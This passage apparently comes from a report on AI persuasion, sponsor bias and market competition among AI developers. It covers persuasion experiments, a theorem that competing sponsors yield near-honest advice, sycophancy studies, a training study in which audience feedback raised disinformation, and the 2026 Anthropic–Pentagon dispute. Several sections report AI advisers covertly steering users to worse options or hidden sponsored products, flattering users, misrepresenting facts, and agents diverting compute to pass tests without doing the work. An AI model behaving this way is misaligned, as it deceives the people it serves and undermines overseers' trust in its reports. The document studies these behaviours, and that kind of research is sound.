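The difference in size makes sense given how much room each AI has to argue. A chatbot that can argue only when the topic arises gets few chances, and it has to fit its case into an answer about something else. An open conversation is devoted to one issue, so the AI can present a lot of relevant evidence coherently. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that this ability is what seems to make AI persuasive. In earlier election experiments, chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

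Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. Their conclusion is fair for a covert slant on one policy over two months. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had some 1,050 people, too few to easily distinguish an effect of 0.034 standard deviations from zero. The experiment also pushed people away from whatever they already believed, whereas a sponsor would probably push everyone the same way. If half of a country's voters used the sponsor's chatbot and each point of the effect carried over to the ballot, the vote would shift by half a point, enough to decide only a very close election.

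The experiment is weaker evidence about a slant that lasts for years, or one on a subject where people have no prior view. It also altered only one chatbot, so participants still had friends, newspapers and other AIs to correct the slant. If every chatbot leaned the same way, there would be fewer sources of correction, so the result is more reassuring about one sponsor's bias than about a shared bias.

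The 21 points should be read with similar caution, because the effect of a persuasive conversation fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of it remained after a month. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about 8 would be left, which would still be a large effect for one conversation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least, so sponsors' AIs differ in how persuasive they are as well as in which side they favour.

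But people have to take part in such a conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasive power AIs show in experiments has not yet appeared in real politics. It may appear first in voting advice, because someone who asks a chatbot how to vote has chosen to have that conversation. So the rise from 2 answers to 34 in the Princeton tests is worth watching, though it is small.

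Covert influence works much better on everyday decisions. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult an AI adviser about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a friend. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers shifted users' preferences by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. At least three-quarters of the users still called them helpful.

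| What the AI did | Length | Largest shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Argued covertly about an economic policy | Eight weeks | 1 |
| Argued openly about the same policy | One conversation | 21 |
| Covertly promoted a worse way to handle an emotional problem | One consultation | 20 |
| Covertly promoted a worse product or financial choice | One consultation | 38 |

The experiments measured different things, so their figures are not strictly comparable. But few people have firm opinions about fitness trackers, and the participants had asked for advice on choosing one. The Open Markets Institute's worry about agents that shop for their users therefore has better experimental support than the fear that a chatbot will quietly change how its users vote.

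Slanted editing could influence politics without persuading the user. When the Oxford researchers simulated how AI-edited posts would spread through real networks from X and Facebook, small changes to each post accumulated and shifted opinion across the network. Nobody has yet observed this outside a simulation.

### What comparing rivals leaves out

Switching AIs can change how warmly the AI describes a politician, whether it refuses a request, and how much an advertisement affects its advice. Switching is less likely to change the style of an answer, the first idea offered, or a mistake on a hard question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how diverse a set of models is. On Kim and colleagues' Helm figures, a hospital that checked one model's answer against another's would get no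 warning in 60 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, because the models would give the same wrong answer.

Comparing rival models is least useful for detecting bias where their developers share an interest. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, but all three would benefit if courts seldom held developers liable for bad advice, or if people used AI for decisions they now make themselves. If every model leaned slightly towards those positions, a second model's answer would seem to confirm the first's. The studies of slant above mostly concern politicians, parties and familiar moral disputes, so they provide little evidence about this kind of bias. To find it, researchers would have to put the same questions to models and to a representative sample of the public, as Mitic and colleagues did with their ten dilemmas.

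## Whether competition makes biased AIs serve their users

Comparing rival AIs cannot expose a bias that all their developers share. Where the biases differ, competition may help users notice them and also give each developer a reason to offer honest advice, even if none of them puts its users first. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition creates this incentive under certain conditions. Their theorem is a precise version of the hope that Brin and OpenAI's founders held.

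### A game between sponsors

Suppose a doctor is choosing treatments, and the right one depends on facts about the patient that she can't see but an AI could infer from test results. Several sponsors offer her AIs. Each sponsor commits to how its AI will respond in any conversation, much as a developer fixes a model's parameters before releasing it. The doctor studies all the AIs, works out how well she would do on average with each, and uses only the best one. A hospital that signs a contract with one supplier after a trial period does roughly the same.

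The sponsors care about what the doctor does, not whether she picks their AI. A drug company earns the same from a prescription whether its own AI or a rival's recommended the drug.

Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the value to the doctor of taking action *a* when the facts are *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be the value to sponsor *i*, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Market alignment holds with error *ε* if there are weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state of the facts:

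|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*

Some weighted mix of the sponsors' interests, plus a constant, has to come within *ε* of the doctor's interests, but no single sponsor has to want what she wants. The constant does not matter, because adding a fixed amount to everyone's payoff changes nobody's choices.

The theorem concerns Nash equilibria, situations in which no sponsor could do better by changing its own AI while the others kept theirs the same. Let *V* be what the doctor would get from a single AI whose sponsor wanted exactly what she wants. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium she gets at least *V* − 2*ε*.

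### Why the guarantee holds

The proof starts by supposing the opposite, that in some equilibrium the doctor's average payoff *P* is below *V* − 2*ε*. Any sponsor could then replace its AI with the one that a perfectly aligned sponsor would offer. The doctor would choose that AI because it would be better for her than any other available, and she would get *V*. Her payoff would be the same whichever sponsor did this, because she would use the same AI and take the same actions.

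In an equilibrium no sponsor gains by switching. Each sponsor's average payoff with the aligned AI is therefore no higher than its payoff now, and the same must be true of the weighted mix of their payoffs. But the mix stays within *ε* of the doctor's own payoff, apart from the constant. With the aligned AI the mix is worth at least *V* − *c* − *ε*, and at present it is worth at most *P* − *c* + *ε*. So:

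*V* − *c* − *ε* ≤ *P* − *c* + *ε*

The constant cancels, which leaves *P* ≥ *V* − 2*ε* and contradicts the starting assumption.

If the sponsors' interests together add up to the doctor's, they cannot all benefit from misleading her. Bad advice that harms her enough also harms at least one sponsor, who can win her over with better advice. The argument does not depend on goodwill or a regulator.

### Two drug markets

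Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with medical AIs that drug companies sponsor. Each company wants patients to do well but also wants doctors to prescribe its own drug. To see how the theorem works with invented numbers, suppose half the patients need drug A and half need drug B, and the doctor can't tell them apart. The right drug is worth 0.50 to her and the wrong one 0.45. Each company's payoff is the same as hers, plus a bonus of 0.20 whenever she prescribes its drug. Every patient gets one drug or the other, so the average of the two companies' payoffs is always the doctor's payoff plus 0.10. Market alignment therefore holds exactly, with *ε* equal to zero.

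If the doctor uses company A's AI and it recommends drug A for everyone, she can do no better by guessing, so suppose she follows the advice. Half her patients get the wrong drug and she averages 0.475. Company A gets 0.675 and company B gets 0.475. If B now offers an AI that identifies the right drug for each patient, the doctor switches to it. B then sells to half the patients and gets 0.50 plus half the bonus, or 0.60, which is more than the 0.475 it gets when A's AI misleads her.

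A company cannot keep the doctor by being only slightly more honest than its rival. If B's AI recommended drug A to only some of the patients who needed it, A could win the doctor back with a slightly more honest AI. As in a price war, each company would keep outdoing the other until the advice was completely honest. The companies could not gain by colluding either, because their combined payoff is highest when every patient gets the right drug.

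In a variant of this example, both companies get the 0.20 bonus from any prescription, perhaps because each sells both drugs, and half the patients need no drug. The right treatment is still worth 0.50 and the wrong one 0.45.

| Market | Advice the doctor gets | Doctor | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company profits from its own drug | A's AI recommends drug A for everyone | 0.475 | 0.675 | 0.475 |
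| | B offers honest advice and wins her over | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Both companies profit from any drug | Both AIs recommend a drug for everyone | 0.475 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| | B offers honest advice and wins her over | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

In the second market, B could still win the doctor with honest advice, but it would earn 0.60 instead of 0.675, so it doesn't try. The doctor gets 0.475, exactly what she would get by treating everyone alike without any AI. Ten competing drug companies would leave her no better off than two. The theorem remains true, but every weighted mix of the companies' payoffs includes the drug bonus, and the closest fit misses her interests by 0.10. The theorem guarantees her only 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, which is less than she would get by always choosing the wrong treatment.

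Even a small shared bonus can make overprescribing profitable. Each patient who gets an unnecessary drug lowers the companies' payoff by 0.05, because they share the doctor's concern for patients, so any bonus above 0.05 outweighs that loss. Competition removes sponsors' conflicting biases but leaves a shared bias in place.

One sponsor that profits when the doctor prescribes too little would help her more than any number of extra drug companies. Suppose a health insurer offers a third AI, and the insurer's payoff equals the doctor's, plus 0.20 whenever she prescribes nothing. The insurer gets 0.475 while the drug companies push drugs, but would get 0.60 by offering honest advice, so it makes the offer and the doctor accepts.

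Today's developers share an interest in having people hand decisions to AI, which could work like the bonus in the second market. An AI that often told people to ask a neighbour or a lawyer instead would probably need a sponsor with a different interest, such as a trade union, a bar association or a public broadcaster. Adding many more AI companies would not necessarily provide such a sponsor.

The economist Pinter, of the Bank for International Settlements, describes a related limit in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). In the model, companies give computing power to AI agents that have goals of their own and may divert some of it to unauthorised tasks, such as passing tests without doing the work. Prices limit this diversion. When agents divert more, companies want fewer workers, wages fall, and the AI's remaining useful work becomes more profitable, which gives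 agents that care partly about profit a reason to return to it. But diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that would reduce every company's income without reducing the agents' private rewards. That risk makes useful work less attractive to the agents, and diversion can settle at a high level. When Pinter asked frontier models for plausible figures, their central estimates implied fairly little diversion for now, but models' guesses about how AIs will behave are weak evidence.

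### Competing persuaders in economics

Economists have studied rival advisers by extending Bayesian persuasion, a model Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In the original model, an informed sender commits in advance to what it will reveal, and a receiver who knows this draws the best conclusion she can. Later work added more senders. According to Collina and colleagues, Dilip Ravindran and Zhihan Cui showed in 2020 that senders with directly opposed interests reveal everything, as long as the receiver has a different best action for every possible state of the facts. Ronen Gradwohl and colleagues found in 2022 that competition can also make senders fully honest when the receiver listens to only one of them. This result requires each sender to suspect that a rival might be perfectly aligned with the receiver. The 2026 theorem needs neither assumption, only a suitable mix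 of interests.

Collina and colleagues also show that the mix is not enough without rivalry. Their example is a trial in which two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets the same payoff as the judge for a conviction and nothing for an acquittal, while the defence lawyer gets the same payoff as the judge for an acquittal and nothing for a conviction. The two lawyers' payoffs therefore add up exactly to the judge's.

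Suppose the prosecutor and the defence lawyer each choose a strategy as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor calls every defendant guilty, because a judge who learns nothing will convict. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, along with half the guilty ones. A defendant whom the lawyer calls innocent is then as likely to be innocent as guilty, and a judge who acquits when the odds are even will acquit them all. She reaches the right verdict in two-thirds of cases, the same as if she had convicted everyone. If each side takes the other into account, the prosecutor does better by telling the judge which defendants are guilty.

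So combining several slanted AI answers may not give a user the truth, even if the slants are opposed. The user needs each sponsor to expect its rivals to reveal what it hides. Collina and colleagues think this becomes more likely as developers pay closer attention to one another.

They prove two further versions of the guarantee for users who consult every AI before acting. One requires that a perfectly aligned AI could teach the user exactly which action is best for her. The other allows for approximate learning and for users who sometimes choose a slightly worse option, but is looser.

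### Does a suitable mix exist?

Opposed commercial interests, as in the first drug market, can make market alignment hold. Random error can too. Suppose that every developer tries to serve the user and misses in its own direction. If the misses are independent, their average will be close to the target. With *A* possible actions and *Y* possible states of the facts, Collina and colleagues show that the average of the AIs comes within *ε* of the user's interests, with a chance of failure of at most *δ*, once the number of AIs exceeds:

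[ln(2*AY*) − ln *δ*] / (2*ε*²)

With ten actions, ten states, an error of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives 415 AIs. It is conservative, so fewer might be enough, but it guarantees nothing for five frontier developers. It also assumes that errors are independent, whereas Kim and colleagues found that rival models often make the same mistakes.

Collina and colleagues tested whether a good mix exists in practice. In one experiment, they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to rely on common sense like an everyday person, had it score 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, and treated the scores as the user's interests. They then created 100 AIs by giving the same model reworded versions of the instructions. The best weighted mix of the 100 had about 52 per cent less error than the best single AI. In another experiment, the user's interests were the average ratings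 that people gave to films in the MovieLens dataset, and 100 AIs with reworded instructions tried to rate films as a typical viewer would. The best mix cut the error by about 71 per cent when the weights had to add up to 1, and by about 75 per cent when they did not.

The choice of weights mattered a great deal. On MovieLens, a simple average of all 100 AIs was worse than the best single one, and the best mix without the restriction on weights used only about 26 of them. The results also held when variations on six distinct characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher and a legal analyst for the moral scenarios, replaced the reworded instructions.

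These tests are favourable to the theory in two ways. The 100 AIs were all one company's model with different instructions, so the tests provide little evidence about whether a mix of Google's and Meta's interests would match a user's. The tests also measured average error, while the theorem requires a close fit for every action in every situation. A mix that fits well on average can still fail badly in a few cases.

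Polling data offers a more realistic check because the people and their opinions are real. Collina and colleagues compared individual Americans' answers to Pew Research Center surveys with the opinions of nine language models. On the survey topics they report, a weighted mix of models matched people better than the best single model, and the match generally improved as they added models. But a model's survey answers are only an imperfect measure of its sponsor's interests, since a company may build a model with moderate opinions and still want its users to buy something.

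The researchers also computed equilibria for small markets of up to six AIs, using payoff tables that they had mostly invented, though one came from film ratings by fans of different genres. Even in her worst equilibrium, the user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. Going from one AI to two improved her outcome significantly in most cases, and adding more tended to help further. No company or language model made any decisions in these simulations, so they check the mathematics and show how cautious the guarantee is.

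Whether real companies would reach an equilibrium is uncertain. In the theorem's game, one exists whenever the AIs can reveal everything they know, because if two of them do so, neither can change what the user learns by acting alone. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) shows that a larger market, in which a platform stands between developers and users, may have no equilibrium.

### Many users and one model

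The doctor was the only user in her market, but a chatbot has users who want different things. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the game to many users and find that the result depends on whether sponsors can treat users differently.

In the personalised version, each sponsor can commit to a separate way of answering each user. The condition on interests is that each sponsor's payoff is a sum of separate pieces, one for each user's actions, and that each user's interests are close to a weighted mix of the pieces that concern her. In every equilibrium, each user then does almost as well as she would with an AI aligned to her alone that knew only what all the sponsors know. This is because a sponsor can win over a dissatisfied user without changing what it tells the others.

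If each sponsor must offer everyone the same model, the guarantee can fail. Suppose Ann and Ben are each thinking of opening a shop in one of ten towns. Only one town has enough customers, and both sponsors' AIs know which. Opening there is worth 1 to either of them, opening elsewhere is worth 0, and staying at home is worth 0.2. A blind guess is worth 0.1 on average, so without advice they stay at home. The first sponsor gets one-third if Ann finds the right town and two-thirds if Ben stays at home. The second sponsor gets one-third if Ben finds the right town and two-thirds if Ann stays at home.

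With personalised AIs, the first sponsor tells Ann where to go and the second tells Ben, so both users get 1. Each sponsor's payoff falls from two-thirds to one-third, but either would do worse by holding back while the other helped its favourite. With one model for everyone, whatever helps Ann also helps Ben. Each sponsor would rather keep both at home than see both succeed, so in one equilibrium the AIs reveal nothing and the users get 0.2. Full honesty is also an equilibrium, because neither sponsor could undo it alone. With a shared model, Ann and Ben's payoffs therefore depend on which equilibrium the market reaches.

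There is a parallel in pricing. Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives showed in 1988 that companies compete harder for each customer when they can charge each one a different price, and that customers can gain as a result.

A stronger condition restores the guarantee for anonymous models. Every sponsor's payoff must be close to a mix of its users' interests, giving no user's interests negative weight, and its AI must be able to reveal everything it knows. Even then, a new user can remove the protection. In an example from Collina and colleagues, a sponsor has one user, who gets full information and a payoff of 1. When a second user arrives whom the sponsor would rather keep uninformed, the sponsor stops informing anyone, and the first user's payoff falls to two-thirds. In a personalised market, existing users keep their guarantee whoever joins.

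The researchers tested both conditions on surveys from 2017 and 2021, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the sponsors. The weaker condition fitted well, and the fit improved as they added models. Some groups were consistently harder to match, and among political groups the very conservative were the hardest. The error for the stronger condition was 30 to 40 per cent larger. Many single models gave almost no weight to at least one group, but adding one or two more models filled most of these gaps.

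An open-weight model that people download and run unchanged counts as anonymous in this theory, while a chatbot that remembers its users counts as personalised. So the theory favours the kind of memory that made ChatGPT lean slightly towards each user's party in the Princeton tests. But a personalised market is harder to supervise, because Ann cannot see what the AI tells Ben. A journalist who tests the chatbot sees only what it tells journalists, so each user has to judge her own version largely by herself.

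### Can users judge?

The theorem assumes that the user knows how good each AI's advice is on average and makes the best possible use of it. Collina and colleagues list this among the assumptions they would most like to relax. A doctor who could observe her patients' recovery might come close to meeting it when some AIs give much better advice than others. Small differences are much harder to detect, as the 7,000 cases needed to catch MedBot suggest, and someone asking how to vote may never find out whether the advice was good.

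Shoppers did poorly in an experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books on offer as "sponsored", then asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book they would receive, using either a search page or one of five leading AI models.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting the promoted books |
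|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The labels made no statistically significant difference. The five models, from American and Chinese companies, did not differ significantly either, so switching between them would have left a shopper about as easy to steer. But all five were following the same instructions, and rivals with different sponsors might follow different ones.

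The shoppers probably lost little. The sponsored books were selected at random and were no worse than the others. People who had chosen under persuasion were about as likely as the rest to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, and only about 5 per cent of them changed their minds after learning about the promotion. Each shopper also used one AI once, whereas the doctor in the theorem can compare all the AIs before she picks one.

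More detailed disclosure may help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain in July 2026. Some saw only a label stating that the chatbot was AI, and others also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. The paper concludes that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. Seeing the instructions comes close to meeting the theorem's assumption that the user knows how each AI will behave before she relies on it.

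Flattery tests users' judgement and may also be a bias that AI systems share. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions about matters such as investments and gifts. Participants stated which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found a similar average level of flattery.

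Yet the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made their answers more accurate on questions that had a correct one. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82 per cent expected the opposite. Even a one-sided adviser apparently raised enough points people had not considered to have this effect. Participants also found an extra-flattering version of the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, so they did not reward ever more flattery.

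This is good news about users, but it does not show that competition will remove the remaining flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) points out that developers tend to gain from the extra use that flattery brings, while users bear the risks. Researchers disagree about what causes the flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training on human ratings can teach a model that agreement is good, while *Don't Blame The Preferences* presents evidence that flattery arises mainly earlier, in pre-training and in training on example answers. Either cause would affect most developers.

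### Advice that can change after the sale

The theorem also assumes that each sponsor commits to how its AI behaves before the doctor chooses one, and that nothing changes afterwards. This is reasonable for a downloaded model, whose parameters are fixed, but less reasonable for a chatbot whose owner can change its instructions in minutes, as xAI did with Grok.

In the first drug market, a company whose honest AI the doctor uses gets 0.60 per patient. If it secretly made the AI push its own drug, it would get 0.675 until she noticed. If she then switched to an honest rival, the company would still get 0.60, so it would have lost nothing by cheating. A real company would lose her subscription, which the model leaves out. The threat of losing customers should therefore deter cheating more at a company that makes its money selling AI than at one that uses AI to sell something else.

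Collina and colleagues accept that AIs that change over time may need a different theory, in which advisers cannot commit in advance. A hospital could restore some commitment by contract, for example by requiring notice and a new trial before its supplier changes the model.

### Training models to win an audience

In the theorem, a sponsor wins users by giving them better outcomes. In many real contests, though, the audience sees only messages and picks the one it likes. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied how learning from such contests changes models. It used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, all under instructions to stay truthful.

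For each of 1,024 training items, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people with different personalities, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, commented on the messages and each chose one. One training method taught the model to write more like the message most of them chose. A second method also taught it to predict their comments. El and Zou then tested the models on another 1,024 items and had GPT-4o check the messages for misconduct.

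Training made the messages more popular, though often only slightly. With the second method, Llama's pitches beat those of its untrained version in 55.9 per cent of simulated choices, and Qwen's social media posts did so in 57.5 per cent. The gain carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. Misconduct also changed, as the share of messages with each fault shows:

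| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

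Misconduct rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, method and fault. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave 78.

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* emphasises relative increases, such as 188.6 per cent more disinformation on social media. That was a rise from about 1 post in 60 to 1 in 21, and Llama's disinformation on social media fell. When El and Zou used another simulated audience, described by age, income and similar traits instead of personality, misconduct rose in only 13 of the 20 combinations. Misrepresentation and populism still increased, while disinformation in campaigns stayed about the same on average and encouragement of harm fell slightly. It is also debatable whether populist rhetoric is a fault, since some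 candidates and voters want it.

*Moloch's Bargain* is consistent with the theorem, because the simulated buyers could not do what the theorem's doctor does. They had only the pitches and no way to find out whether the case was really silicone, so competition rewarded pitches for how they sounded. A real customer could return the case and leave a bad review. El and Zou suggest that training on feedback from real users, who know things the pitch leaves out, might reduce the problem.

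The experiment is therefore most relevant to purchases and votes whose results people cannot check. Some developers limit this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on campaign statements through OpenAI's service, OpenAI's system rejected the job because it concerned elections. They found no comparable barrier to training models for sales or social media attention.

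## Whether AI companies have checked one another

When OpenAI's system refused to train a model on campaign statements, the company was limiting a customer that had no power over it. In February 2026 Anthropic tried to keep two limits on what the US military could do with Claude. The government punished Anthropic, and its main American rivals took the work. The dispute is the clearest test so far of whether AI companies restrain a government or one another, and courts did more to restrain the government than Anthropic's competitors did.

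### Two limits on the military

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how little control Anthropic had over that use. Its policy for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill targets without a human decision. The bans were only contract terms, and Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, or change or switch off a model after delivering it.

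The Pentagon worked under such terms for about two years. After 18 months of vetting, it cleared Anthropic for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that the word "lawful" would give Americans little protection from surveillance because lawmakers had not written existing law with AI in mind. Legal experts told Fortune something similar (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). US agencies can legally buy people's data from brokers, and AI can combine the pieces into a picture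 of someone's whole life.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The threats implied both that Claude was a danger to national security and that it was indispensable.

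Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal designation came days later, under a law Congress passed in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Microsoft (2026) told the court that no American company had publicly received this designation before.

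### Who took the work

On the day of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. Elon Musk's xAI also signed one. On 1 May the Pentagon cleared eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). As of September, the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

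The companies that replaced Anthropic accepted the "lawful" clause it had rejected, though their terms differ in other ways. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of its contract, and Nolan describes Google's.

| Company | Permitted use | Stated limits | How the company could enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until 2026 | Most military and intelligence work | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | By contract only, with no view of how the military used Claude |
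| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional surveillance of Americans; no independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human | With its own filters and security-cleared staff, or by ending the contract |
| Google | Any lawful purpose | The AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight | It has no veto and must adjust its filters if the government asks |

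OpenAI claims that its agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The claim has some merit on monitoring, because the military reaches OpenAI's models only through the cloud, where OpenAI's filters can detect forbidden uses. Anthropic could not monitor use this way. But OpenAI's limit on weapons is narrower than Anthropic's, because it applies only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. The Pentagon directive cited in the contract requires testing of autonomous weapons but does not ban them. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand now, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit later by changing its rules.

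The limit on surveillance became stricter after a public outcry. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued within days that the promised protection was misleading at best. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic". On 2 March OpenAI published new wording that forbids deliberate tracking of Americans, including with data bought from brokers. The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new contract. Competition did help here, since dissatisfied customers could switch to a company that had just turned down the Pentagon.

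Google faced less of an outcry and accepted weaker terms. More than 580 employees signed a letter urging its chief executive to refuse the deal, and the company signed it a day later, according to The Next Web. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, told Fortune that Google's contract lacks even the guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance that OpenAI's seems to contain. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses might undermine the guarantee. Google does still turn down some military work, and in February it quietly left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

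In 2018 employees forced Google out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. This time about a thousand signatures had no effect. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened workers and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise. A Google DeepMind researcher thought automation was making such protests even harder, which is an early, small example of what Hadshar fears, that AI will remove workers' leverage. Google could also point out that its competitors had already signed agreements.

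Outsiders cannot check most of these terms. The Intercept (2026) noted that OpenAI offered no proof that its contract would hold, and Senator Warren's office complained in a July letter (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the safeguards in its AI contracts.

### Who backed Anthropic

Several rivals and their employees objected to the punishment, even though the companies took the work. OpenAI told the government it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the terms OpenAI had received. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. They warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the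 risks of AI.

Microsoft went further than OpenAI or Google by filing a brief as a company. It asked for a temporary pause so that contractors would not have to remove Claude from their products immediately. Its motives were largely commercial, because it builds Claude into software it sells to the Pentagon. It also worried that officials might use the same label in future contract disputes with other companies. In the brief, Microsoft agreed with Anthropic that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or let machines start a war on their own. Less than two months later, Microsoft was on the Pentagon's list of approved suppliers for classified networks.

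The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from former judges, retired officers, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups and technology trade associations. It lists OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity, but not the companies themselves. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, filed the one brief supporting the government.

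Companies had good reason to stop there. A court ruling that forbids the government to ruin a supplier for arguing with it in public protects every supplier. But a company that also insisted on Anthropic's two bans would have lost the contract, and only Anthropic was willing to lose it.

### What the courts did

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a hearing before penalising it, and misused the 2010 law.

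Her reasoning relied heavily on what officials had done. The government had feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude or disable it during an operation, but eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo justified it, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes, but she objected to the punishment.

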